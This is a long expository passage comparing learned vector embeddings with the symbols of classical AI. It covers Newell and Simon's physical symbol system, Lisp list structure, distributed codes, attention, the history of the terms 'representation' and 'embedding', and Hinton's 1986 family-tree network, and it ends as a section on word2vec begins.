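# Vector embeddings as symbols: how learned representations relate to the symbols of classical AI

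## What did classical AI mean by a symbol, and what is an embedding?

Classical AI is the tradition that models intelligence as the manipulation of symbol structures according to rules. It took shape in the mid-1950s, and in 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. The rival tradition, connectionism, models intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. Today's language models are connectionist. They compute with embeddings, which are learned vectors (lists of numbers) that each stand for an item such as a word, an object or a concept.

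A symbol structure and a vector look very different. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) show the same sentence as a tree of words and as a long row of decimals. They point out that networks working with such rows excel in language, mathematics and programming, where symbols had seemed indispensable. Embeddings may now play the role that symbols once did, but judging whether they do requires a fairly exact account of that role.

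### The physical symbol system

The classic account comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), which appeared in print in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures made of instances of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Newell and Simon call the instances of symbols "tokens", but in work on language models a token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary.

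Two further notions connect these structures to things outside them. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Designation therefore gives the system access to an object, and the expression need not resemble that object. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate any expression, that every process the machine can perform is designated by some expression, and that the machine can create expressions and change them in arbitrary ways. Expressions must also persist until something changes them, and their number must be essentially unlimited.

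The idea that symbols designate, or refer to, something came later. Formal logic had treated proof as a game with meaningless marks, and Turing's machines read and wrote strings of zeroes and ones that seemed to refer to nothing. Newell and Simon date the change to the invention of list processing in 1956, which let a list hold the memory addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking them where the data were, because the lists contained only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

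Newell and Simon draw the physical symbol system hypothesis from this definition. It holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Sufficient* means that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. *Necessary* means that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. General intelligent action means behaviour with the scope of human action, which serves the system's ends and adapts to its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

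Newell and Simon put this forward as an empirical claim. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs that played games, solved puzzles and scheduled resources. For necessity, they cited psychology, where programs modelled how people solve problems. Many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud. They also counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague to build anything from.

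That last argument now looks weak. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the hypothesis in light of language models, which store information as vectors and whose design and training do not explicitly encourage internal symbols. Even GPT-3, an early model of this kind, solved school mathematics problems in written steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. If such models count as generally intelligent, anyone who holds that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence must predict that close enough analysis of the vectors will reveal one. Alternatively, a defender could deny that the models' intelligence is general, or claim only that a symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence.

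In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell ranks the idea of a physical symbol system as AI's most fundamental contribution to cognitive science, but notes that "symbol" is defined within the theory. It is a further hypothesis that the symbols people use every day are symbols in this sense.

### One sentence in Lisp

Lisp, a programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions, makes the definition concrete. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, builds every expression from atomic symbols and ordered pairs. In McCarthy's notation the sentence "cats chase dogs" becomes the list

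(CATS, CHASE, DOGS)

which abbreviates the nested pairs (CATS · (CHASE · (DOGS · NIL))), where NIL marks the end. On the IBM 704, the computer for which McCarthy's group wrote Lisp, each pair takes up one machine word with two fields. The first field holds the location of the item and the second the location of the next pair. With invented locations, the sentence looks like this in memory:

| Location | First field | Second field |
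|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 (CATS) | 101 |
| 101 | 520 (CHASE) | 102 |
| 102 | 540 (DOGS) | NIL |

The table's numbers include a pointer to location 500, but not the letters C-A-T-S. Location 500 is the start of what McCarthy calls the symbol's association list, which holds its printed name and any other information the programmer wants to attach, such as a numerical value, another expression or the location of a routine. The form of the symbol is arbitrary. McCarthy ignores its structure as a string of characters and assumes only that the machine can tell different symbols apart. If a programmer renamed CATS as G47 throughout, every computation would run as before, but the printout would show the new name.

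Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) argue in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that a machine needs pointers because it cannot assemble everything a computation will need in one place beforehand. Knowing in advance which knowledge the computation will use would require having already carried it out. A symbol is a pattern at the place of work that gives access to structures stored elsewhere. This access is limited to the memory, while representing the outside world is a function of the whole system, including what it senses and does. The pointer at location 100, for example, leads to information about cats, not to an actual cat.

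Six jobs of a symbol can be read off this small example.

1. It stands for something. CATS designates whatever the program can reach or act on by means of it.
2. It is exactly the same on each use. Lisp's test *eq* compares two locations and returns true or false. Because each atomic symbol has only one association list, CATS in one expression and CATS in a thousand others all lead to location 500.
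3. It serves as an address for stored knowledge, which the program fetches only when it needs it.
4. It passes general knowledge down to particular cases. Suppose the list for CATS has no entry for fur but holds a pointer to MAMMAL, whose list does. A program that follows the pointer concludes that cats have fur, and a pointer from TOM to CATS extends the conclusion to one animal, unless TOM's own list contains an exception. This is no part of Newell and Simon's definition; programmers construct it from pointers.
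5. It combines into structures. The operation *cons* joins any two expressions into a pair, and the pair can go into a larger one, so "Tom thinks cats chase dogs" can hold the shorter sentence whole.
6. The machine processes it according to its place in the structure. The operation *car* returns the first item of a list, here the chaser, and *caddr* the third, the chased. A rule that the third item runs away makes the dogs flee in (CATS, CHASE, DOGS) and the cats flee in (DOGS, CHASE, CATS).

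Position also matters when Lisp interprets an expression. In the list (CAR, (QUOTE, (CATS, CHASE, DOGS))), the first position holds an operation, and QUOTE marks the inner list as data that should not be evaluated. The interpreter applies *car* to the inner list and returns its first element, CATS. Program and data have the same form, as Newell and Simon's notion of interpretation requires. *Car* works the same way whichever symbols fill the positions, and this kind of generality is the basis for the long-standing criticism that neural networks, unlike Lisp, cannot be relied on to handle familiar parts in new arrangements.

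### From one unit per item to a distributed code

A neural network takes numbers as input, so words must first be converted to numbers. The simplest way is to give each item its own unit. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2017) illustrates this with six symbols, of which *mouse* becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and *cat* becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). This is called a local, or one-hot, code. It keeps much of what made symbols useful, because each vector corresponds to exactly one item and anyone with the key can turn a sequence of vectors back into words without loss.

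A local code also keeps the arbitrariness of symbols, so it can't show that two words have similar meanings. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, gives the example of someone who searches the web for "Seattle motel" and would also welcome pages about a "Seattle hotel". In a local code, *motel* has its single 1 in one position and *hotel* has it in another, so the two are exactly as different as *motel* and *conference*. The vectors are also very long, with one position for every word in a vocabulary that may run to 500,000 or more.

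A distributed code represents each item as a pattern over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Ferrone and Zanzotto's toy example describes a symbol by its number of vowels, consonants and non-alphabetic characters, so *mouse* is (3, 2, 0), *cat* is (1, 2, 0) and *a* is (1, 0, 0). Three numbers are enough to describe six symbols, and *mouse* is closer to *cat* than to *a*, though only in spelling. However, an opening bracket and a closing bracket are both (0, 0, 1), so the code merges two symbols that *eq* would always distinguish.

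A neural network learns an embedding's features during training, without anyone choosing them. Many have no evident meaning to a human reader. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, calls them "a grab bag of stuff" in Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. An embedding can also have thousands of features. One version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers for each token, and GPT-3 uses 12,288.

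The network stores its embeddings in a lookup table with one column per item. Here is an invented table for three words and three dimensions:

| | cat | dog | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Dimension 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dimension 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The table is a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *n* columns, for *d* dimensions and *n* items. The product *W***e**ᵢ, where **e**ᵢ is the one-hot vector of the *i*-th item, is the *i*-th column of *W*. For *dog*, the one-hot vector is (0, 1, 0) and the product is (2, 2, 1). Real programs skip the multiplication and fetch the column by its number.

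At this step a language model does much what a Lisp machine does, using the item's number as an arbitrary address for its content. Reordering the columns and renumbering the vocabulary to match changes nothing. But a Lisp program can go on working with the address 500 without ever reading what is stored there, whereas the network discards the number at once and computes with the vector itself. Whatever the model does with *dog* from then on depends on those three values.

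### Dot product and cosine

The usual way to measure how similar two vectors are starts with the dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results. For *cat* and *dog*, the dot product is 2·2 + 1·2 + 2·1 = 8. For *dog* and *chair*, it is 2·(−2) + 2·1 + 1·2 = 0, and for *cat* and *chair*, it is 1.

The dot product grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement. Double *dog* to (4, 4, 2), and its dot product with *cat* rises to 16 although its direction has not changed. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by both lengths:

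cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The length ‖**a**‖ is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared components, which for each of the three words is √9 = 3. The cosine is then 8/9, or about 0.89, for *cat* and *dog*, about 0.11 for *cat* and *chair*, and 0 for *dog* and *chair*. According to the course notes *Gen AI for Sociology*, the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A University of Alicante course page recommends the dot product as a quicker approximation, which is safe if the lengths are similar.

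The dot product of two one-hot vectors works like Lisp's *eq*, giving 1 if the items are the same and 0 if they are not. The dot product of two embeddings is a graded score, which a search for motels needs in order to find hotels too. But exact identity is harder to determine from a graded score. For example, the vector for *dog* and the same vector doubled have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even though they are different vectors.

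The individual numbers also carry little meaning by themselves. Rotating all three vectors together can change every number in the table, but it leaves every dot product and cosine the same. The table records how the items lie relative to one another. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to coordinates in interstellar space, which place a point only by its nearness to other known points. Newell and colleagues' caution about pointers has a parallel here, because a column of the table leads to other columns, not to an actual dog.

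### What a transformer does with the vectors

The lookup supplies only the starting vectors, which in most current language models then enter a transformer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for such models. Each position in the text has a vector that begins as the embedding of the token there. The transformer's layers each add to this vector in turn, and lecture slides from LUMS (2026) call the running sum the residual stream. A layer's two main parts are attention, which moves information from one token's stream into another's (Rose-Hulman slides, 2025), and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the layers and the lookup table together to improve that prediction.

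Attention uses dot products to compare positions. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each position's running vector. To update the position of "dogs" in "cats chase dogs", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position that "dogs" may read, which in a left-to-right model means itself and the earlier ones. It converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, say 0.7 for "cats", 0.2 for "chase" and 0.1 for "dogs", and uses them to average the value vectors. It then multiplies the result by learned weights and adds it to the running vector of "dogs".

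In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) see this as a form of the memory addressing central to symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct attention to another. Attention does resemble job 3, but only loosely. A Lisp address selects one location, regardless of what is stored there, and returns its entire contents, whereas attention finds its target by matching contents and returns a mixture of value vectors. The mixture is nearly a copy of a single value vector only when one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, and the operation is then hard to distinguish from following a pointer.

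## How did both camps come to use the words "representation" and "embedding"?

Researchers now call both a Lisp list and a column of learned numbers a "representation". In the classical AI of the 1960s and 1970s, the word meant a description of the world in a format a programmer had designed. In most machine learning today, it means a pattern a network has learned. "Embedding" came later, from mathematics, and its meaning has changed about as much.

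### Representation as a description of the world

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) divides intelligence into two parts. The heuristic part solves problems and decides what to do. The epistemological part describes the world so that "the solution of problems follows from the facts expressed in the representation".

McCarthy and Hayes also ask what makes a representation adequate. A list of every particle and the forces between them could be a true picture of the world, which makes it "metaphysically adequate", but nobody could use it to state that dogs chase cats. To do that, a representation must be "epistemologically adequate", meaning that a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. They planned a reasoning program that might store pictures as arrays of dots but would mainly use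 sentences in formal logic. These sentences would describe the program's other data structures, its routines and its goals. The program would carry out a strategy once it had proved that the strategy would work.

McCarthy and Hayes saw limits to this. They noted that ordinary language cannot express what people know about how to recognise a particular face. Neural networks later learned this kind of knowledge from examples. McCarthy and Hayes also considered simulating natural selection, so that intelligence would evolve in mutating programs without anyone having to understand it. They thought this might succeed, but that a program its designer did not understand might get out of control, and they preferred to build intelligent programs by understanding intelligence.

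Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that separate logical facts were too small a unit for representing knowledge. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed the frame, "a data-structure for representing a stereotyped situation", such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots, conditions on what may fill them, and default fillers. For example, a frame for a chase might have slots for the chaser and the chased, require each to be an animal, and use a cat and a mouse as defaults until better information replaced them. If the frame fitted the situation badly, a retrieval network would supply another.

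Minsky wanted a system to recall quickly from partial evidence, guess sensibly and tolerate a poor fit. He expected it to make new frames by adapting old ones, but within a format of slots and pointers that the designer had chosen. He had little patience with the "holism" that others offered instead, because it never turned into a technical proposal.

### Representation as a pattern that a network learns

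*Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two volumes that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) produced with a research group based in San Diego, contained a technical proposal of roughly that kind. Connectionists still use two phrases from the volumes, "internal representation" and "distributed representation".

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), a preprint of a book chapter, explains the phrase "internal representation". A network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world provides. Similar inputs then produce similar outputs, which rules out some simple tasks. One is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in both positions, yet both must give 0.

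A single hidden unit between input and output solves the problem. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with strength 1. The hidden unit switches on if it receives more than 1.5 in total, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit switches on if it receives more than 0.5 in total.

| Inputs | Hidden unit receives | Hidden unit | Output unit receives | Output |
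|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Rumelhart and colleagues call an internal representation a "recoding" of the input in the hidden units. Here it adds one feature, "both inputs are on", and this changes which inputs resemble each other. They describe three ways to obtain such features. A network can develop them without supervision, though they may not suit the task. A researcher can assume a plausible set, as earlier connectionist models of word perception did. Or the network can learn them for the task. The chapter's method for this, now called backpropagation, compares the output with the desired one and sends error signals backwards through the network to adjust its connections.

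Rumelhart and colleagues therefore judged a representation by whether it enabled the output units to give the right answers, whereas McCarthy and Hayes had asked which facts it could express. An observer can describe the hidden unit above as standing for "both", but the network would work equally well without that description.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines the term in its title: "Each entity is represented by a pattern of activity distributed over many computing elements". "Distributed" describes a relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and units, so a unit that helps code fifty animals may also be a local code for a single feature, such as having fur.

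Such a code also changes how information is stored. A Lisp list stays at its address whether or not a program is reading it. In the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. Only the connection strengths persist, each shared among many patterns. The network uses them to re-create a whole pattern from part of it, so there is no sharp line between remembering and plausible guessing.

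Learning spreads in a similar way. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the connections from every unit in the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, corrections tie liking onions to the features that set chimpanzees apart. A network with one unit per animal needs an extra process to generalise like this. Minsky wanted default fillers to do something similar, but a distributed code does it without anyone having to write the defaults.

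Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as a way of implementing symbolic schemes, not as an alternative to them. Their examples of such schemes were semantic networks, which link concepts by labelled relations, and production systems, which apply if-then rules. They added that the implementation has useful properties of its own, which the more abstract schemes may capture only coarsely. Hinton's list of his own papers, *Representation in Neural Networks*, fits this view. It begins with a 1981 paper on implementing semantic networks in parallel hardware, followed by *Symbols among the neurons* (1985), in which David Touretzky and Hinton built two production systems out of neuron-like units, with rules that could contain variables. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) presented a network that learned its own patterns for the members of two family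 trees.

### Rejecting the word, then naming a field after it

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to do without the notion of representation. His *Intelligence without representation* (1991) describes mobile robots built in layers, such as one that avoids obstacles and another that makes the robot wander. Each layer connects sensing to action, and the robot keeps no central model of the room because it can always sense the room again. Brooks accepted that one process passed numbers to another, but denied that these numbers stood for anything. The numbers might well count as an internal representation under Rumelhart and colleagues' definition, which requires only a recoding between input and output.

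Brooks mainly criticized classical AI, but he also distanced himself from connectionists, who he thought were hoping that distributed representations would arise in their networks. By 1991, a critic of representation therefore had to argue with both camps.

Connectionists later named a field after the word. *Representation Learning*, a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, describes the aim as learning representations that make it "easier to extract useful information" when building classifiers or other predictors, which is close to the test of 1985. Bengio and his colleagues hoped that training could replace the work engineers put into designing input features by hand. The International Conference on Learning Representations, founded by Bengio and Yann LeCun, first met in the same year. Researchers in the classical tradition had held a conference on knowledge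 representation and reasoning since 1989.

Who makes a representation is a separate question from what form it takes, so the change was not simply one from written symbols to learned patterns. Connectionists have designed patterns by hand, as in the models of word perception. Boleda (2025) points out in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that computational linguists also came to combine symbolic categories with machine learning. People chose the categories and labelled examples with them, and a program learned from the examples how to process new text. Representation learning was new because nobody supplied the categories.

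### Embedding, from a map to a vector

In mathematics, an embedding is a mapping that places one object inside another and preserves its structure. Different points must stay different, and the mapping must also preserve nearness, distance or some other relation, depending on the branch of mathematics. For example, drawing a railway network on paper so that lines meet only at stations embeds the network in the plane. The word refers to the whole mapping, not to the coordinates of one station.

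Random projection, one of the techniques in the survey by Ferrone and Zanzotto, stays close to this meaning. It multiplies long vectors by a matrix *W* of suitably scaled random numbers to get vectors with only *k* components. A result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that for *m* points, such a matrix can keep the squared distance between every two points **x** and **y** almost unchanged:

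(1 − ε)‖**x** − **y**‖² ≤ ‖*W***x** − *W***y**‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖**x** − **y**‖²

This requires *k* to be at least 8 log(*m*)/ε², where log is the natural logarithm. For a vocabulary of 500,000 words in a one-hot code and an allowed error of 20 per cent (ε = 0.2), about 2,600 components are enough, instead of 500,000. The squared distance between any two one-hot vectors is 2, and after the projection it lies between 1.6 and 2.4.

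This projection is an excellent embedding in the mathematician's sense, but it is useless for finding hotels. In the one-hot code, *motel* is exactly as far from *hotel* as from *conference*, and the projection keeps those distances approximately equal. Useful word vectors have to place some words closer together than others. The one-hot code can't supply that structure, so in practice it comes from how people use words.

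Linguists had suggested this source in the 1950s. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings also differ in their distribution, the contexts where they occur. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Papers on word vectors often quote Firth's sentence, though his essay is mostly about a broader "context of situation" and offers little guidance on how to count a word's neighbours.

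Vectors built from such counts are called "distributional", which is easily confused with "distributed". "Distributional" refers to where the numbers come from, while "distributed" means that each item is represented across many numbers. Ferrone and Zanzotto treat distributional vectors as a special case of distributed ones.

Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, turned the idea into a working method for document search. It starts from a large table of how often each term occurs in each document. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, approximates the table with about 100 dimensions. Terms that occur in similar documents end up close together, so a search can find a relevant document that contains none of the words in the query. Deerwester and colleagues called the results "vectors of factor weights."

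Bengio and three co-authors then combined this line of work with the connectionist one. Their 2003 neural language model gave each of about 17,000 words a vector of 30 to 100 numbers and learned these vectors while learning to predict the next word. They called the vectors "feature vectors" and used the 1986 phrase "distributed representation" for words. In 2010 Joseph Turian, Lev Ratinov and Bengio reported that distributed word representations were called "word embeddings". Three years later Google's word2vec made it possible to learn such vectors with little computation, processing more than a billion words in less than a day, although the titles of its two best-known papers still use the word "representations".

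"Embedding" now usually means the vector for one item, whereas a mathematician would use the term for the map that assigns vectors to all the items. The item can be a word, sentence, image, customer or protein. In a language model, the term can refer either to the starting vector from the lookup table or to what that vector has become several layers later.

Few people who use the word this way check that different items remain distinct. Ferrone and Zanzotto's toy code fails this test because it represents both brackets identically. They treat the old requirement as a matter of degree. For them, how recognisable the symbols are in a distributed code depends on how far the encoding matrix is invertible, meaning how well one can recover the word from its vector.

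### Two camps with one vocabulary

The classical camp got its best-known name, "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), while its rival was reviving. The phrase comes from Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, published in 1985, the same year as the backpropagation preprint. Haugeland knew the tradition well and had included a shorter version of Minsky's essay on frames in his 1981 anthology *Mind Design*. In the 1985 book, GOFAI is the view that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that such thinking amounts to the automatic manipulation of symbols inside them. The field had simply called itself AI and did not need a name for this view until there was a serious alternative.

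Five years later, in November 1990, the two vocabularies appeared together in a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal for classical work. Hinton edited the issue, which was on "connectionist symbol processing". Touretzky contributed BoltzCONS, a network that built and altered linked lists, the structures that Lisp makes with *cons*. It stored them as distributed patterns and retrieved them by content instead of by the memory addresses a conventional computer uses. Jordan Pollack trained networks to compress trees into vectors of fixed length, Paul Smolensky used tensor products to attach symbols to positions, and Hinton wrote about parts and wholes, a theme he later pursued with groups of neurons called capsules. These papers proposed new ways to hold lists, trees and variables, all familiar to Lisp programmers, in patterns of activity.

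Kanerva (1997), who cites 1990 papers by all four, defines representation in a way that either camp could accept, as "how information is laid out in bits in some physical medium". Under this definition, a computer record with fields is a local representation, because the meaning of each bit depends on where it is. McCarthy's two-field machine words and the activities of a network both fit the definition. But it is neutral only because it leaves out the questions that had divided the camps, such as whether a representation needs parts and what makes it about anything.

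The two camps even meant different things by "implementation", the word Hinton and colleagues had used to try to reconcile them. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it to play down connectionism, accepting that networks might implement the classical approach but no more than that. Hinton and colleagues thought the implementation mattered because it produced generalisation and recall from partial cues.

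The researchers themselves also appear to have remained apart. For *Neurons spike back*, a social history of AI, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", took the 100 authors these cite most, and linked those who are often cited together. An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups split this network into two. They also searched the Web of Science database in February 2018 for each camp's vocabulary. Terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Hopfield network" returned 106,278 connectionist publications, while "expert system", "theorem prover", "Lisp" and similar terms returned 65,522 symbolic ones.

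Cardon and colleagues begin their history with the adaptive machines of cybernetics. In the decades that followed, the symbolic camp mocked and ostracised neural networks, which then returned with the help of massive data and computing power. The split between the authors on the map is striking because critics have to cite the school they attack, which should pull the two groups together. However, the map pools publications from many years, so it doesn't show whether the groups were drawing closer by the end.

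The comparison of influence depends heavily on the search terms. The symbolic list includes "knowledge representation", but the connectionist list includes neither "distributed representation" nor "embedding". A paper that merely applies a neural network to an engineering problem counts as connectionist. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the 2016 paper on the Go program AlphaGo, matches both lists by its title alone.

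Boleda argues for a real convergence between the two approaches, which she calls "symbolic" and "continuous". In her view, language models combine them, since a network can learn to behave almost discretely where that helps and in a graded way elsewhere. Other names for the divide vary by field. Cognitive scientists speak of classicism and connectionism, authors in AI use a variety of terms, and in linguistics a related dispute separates generative from cognitive linguists.

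*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), an essay on AI's recent results in mathematics, resists this kind of settlement. It argues that symbol systems are external tools that people and networks learn to use, and that the intelligence using them is not itself a classical symbol system. In a footnote, however, its author explains that the essay mostly uses "symbol" in the classical sense to suit the debate, but that they regard symbols as subjective and graded. Someone who uses "symbol" in the second sense could agree that networks have symbols without agreeing that they have symbols in Newell and Simon's sense.

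The shared words hid a disagreement about whether a representation must contain its constituents as parts. Ferrone and Zanzotto describe it with a distinction that the philosopher Tim van Gelder drew in 1990. In *concatenative* composition, an expression contains its symbols unaltered, as (CATS, CHASE, DOGS) contains CATS. *Functional* composition requires only a general and reliable process that produces the expression from its constituents, and the result may be a vector in which no stretch of numbers is the vector for *cats*. Both camps can call such a vector a representation of the sentence. To a classicist, it lacks the parts that rules would need to work on, but a connectionist may reply that the network can use the information about cats without isolating it.

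## How does a network turn a word into a vector that carries meaning?

In 1983 most AI researchers assumed that a machine could use words skilfully only if people built the meanings in. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls sharing that assumption while interviewing Hinton for a magazine article. Minsky's frames fit the assumption well, since a programmer had to write their slots and defaults. A language model, however, is never given anything like a dictionary. The vectors in its lookup table begin as random numbers, and training changes them whenever the model predicts badly. A network from 1986, small enough to inspect completely, shows how this training can produce meaning.

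### The family-tree network

Hinton trained the network on two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret, and Jennifer marries Charles. The Italian family has the same structure, with Roberto in Christopher's place, Alfonso in Colin's and so on.

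The facts take the form of triples such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer), with twelve possible relations, such as father and niece. The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third. The two families yield 104 such questions. The question (Colin, aunt) has two correct answers, Jennifer and Margaret.

| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the first person, 12 for the relation |
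| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relation |
| Central | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

The input is a one-hot code, which Hinton chose because it makes all people equally similar and so gives no hint of who is old or who is related to whom. The forms of most words also give no hint of their meanings, since words with similar meanings seldom have similar forms. Each unit in the later layers multiplies each activity it receives by the weight (strength) of that connection, adds the results to get a total *x*, and sets its own activity to *y* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1.

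The step from 24 person units to six is a bottleneck. Only one of the 24 is on at a time, so the six units receive just the six weights that lead from it. Colin's six weights form one column of a lookup table with six rows and 24 columns, and are what we would now call his embedding. Six units are too few to give each person a separate unit. With graded activities, they could still hold 24 unrelated patterns, but it would then be hard for the small layers above to compute the answers. This is much easier if people who play similar roles in the triples have similar patterns.

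Training began with small random weights and used 100 of the 104 questions. The error to reduce was

*E* = ½ Σ (*y* − *d*)²

where *y* is the activity of an output unit, *d* is the desired activity, and the sum covers all output units and all questions. Backpropagation calculates how *E* depends on each weight, and after each sweep through the questions the program moved every weight a little in the direction that lowers *E*. For the weight from input unit *i* to unit *j* in the second layer, the required quantity is

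∂*E*/∂*w*ⱼᵢ = (∂*E*/∂*x*ⱼ) · *y*ᵢ

The last factor, *y*ᵢ, is 0 for everyone except the person in the question. An error about Colin's aunts therefore changes Colin's column and none of the other 23, but it also changes the weights in the later layers, which all 24 people share. Each person's vector is learned from the facts in which that person comes first, and the same later layers must be able to use all the vectors.

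After 1,500 sweeps the network answered every training question correctly, and Hinton could read features off the weights. One of the six person units mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. No triple mentions generations, but encoding them is useful because the relations depend on them. Colin belongs to the youngest generation, so his aunt must belong to the middle one. An aunt must also be a woman, and Colin's family is English, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. The network needs one more distinction to rule out Victoria, Colin's mother. Hinton calls a step of this kind, from features of some fillers to features of another, a "micro-inference".

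None of the six units encoded whether the first person was male or female. Hinton found this surprising at first, but the choice of relations probably explains it. "Aunt", for example, already determines the sex of the answer, and it makes no difference whether the first person is a nephew or a niece. If the list had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have been useful. An embedding can therefore lack a property that people consider basic if the training task doesn't require it.

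The four remaining questions tested whether the network could generalize beyond its training examples. Hinton trained it twice, starting from different random weights, and it answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of the same network, mentions only the perfect score. A method that relied on which people occur together would have failed, because the correct answer had never followed the person named in the question during training, while other names had.

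But four questions are very few, and the second family made them easier. Colin's pattern is much like Alfonso's apart from the unit for nationality, so what the network learned about one helped it with the other. In all four test answers, the counterpart in the other family was also slightly active.

### Two theories of meaning

Hinton began the 1986 paper with two theories of what a concept is. According to the componential theory, it is a set of features. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he describes the meaning of "cat" this way, as a large bunch of active features such as being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. The theory explains why cats resemble dogs, because their features overlap, but it gives no obvious way to represent which is chasing the other. According to the structuralist theory, a concept's relations to other concepts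 define it. The natural network for this theory has one unit per concept and encodes the relations in the connections between units. Such a unit has no internal structure, so it cannot be similar to another.

Hinton now describes the family-tree network as a tiny language model that unified the two theories. If a triple is read as a three-word sentence, the network predicts its last word. This claim is the main subject of Hinton's abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, and he repeated it in a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). The network learns features for words, using the relations between the words as its learning signal. It stores a way to convert each word into features and a way for those features to interact and predict the features of the next word, but it does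 not store the sentences themselves.

This describes the mechanism accurately, since the corrections to Colin's column come only from triples about Colin. But Hinton did not present the network as a unification in 1986. His paper offered a "fundamentally different method" from the two obvious ones, giving a concept a separate pattern for each role it can play. Six weights leading out of an input unit represent Colin as the first person, and another six leading into an output unit represent him as the answer. Nothing makes the two sets agree. A Lisp program uses the same symbol in both positions, so it can immediately check that they hold the same person. Hinton thought a network could do this by translating each pattern into a single standard one, but he left that mechanism out.

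In a 2024 talk in Las Vegas, Hinton called the structuralist theory "the symbolic AI theory" (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*). The name is fair for semantic networks. But Newell and Simon defined symbols by designation, which gives a system access to an object or process. Fodor, who defended classical symbols for decades, denied that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its meaning. A network can combine relations with features, but that doesn't settle what classical AI meant by a symbol.

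### Word2vec and the arithmetic of analogies

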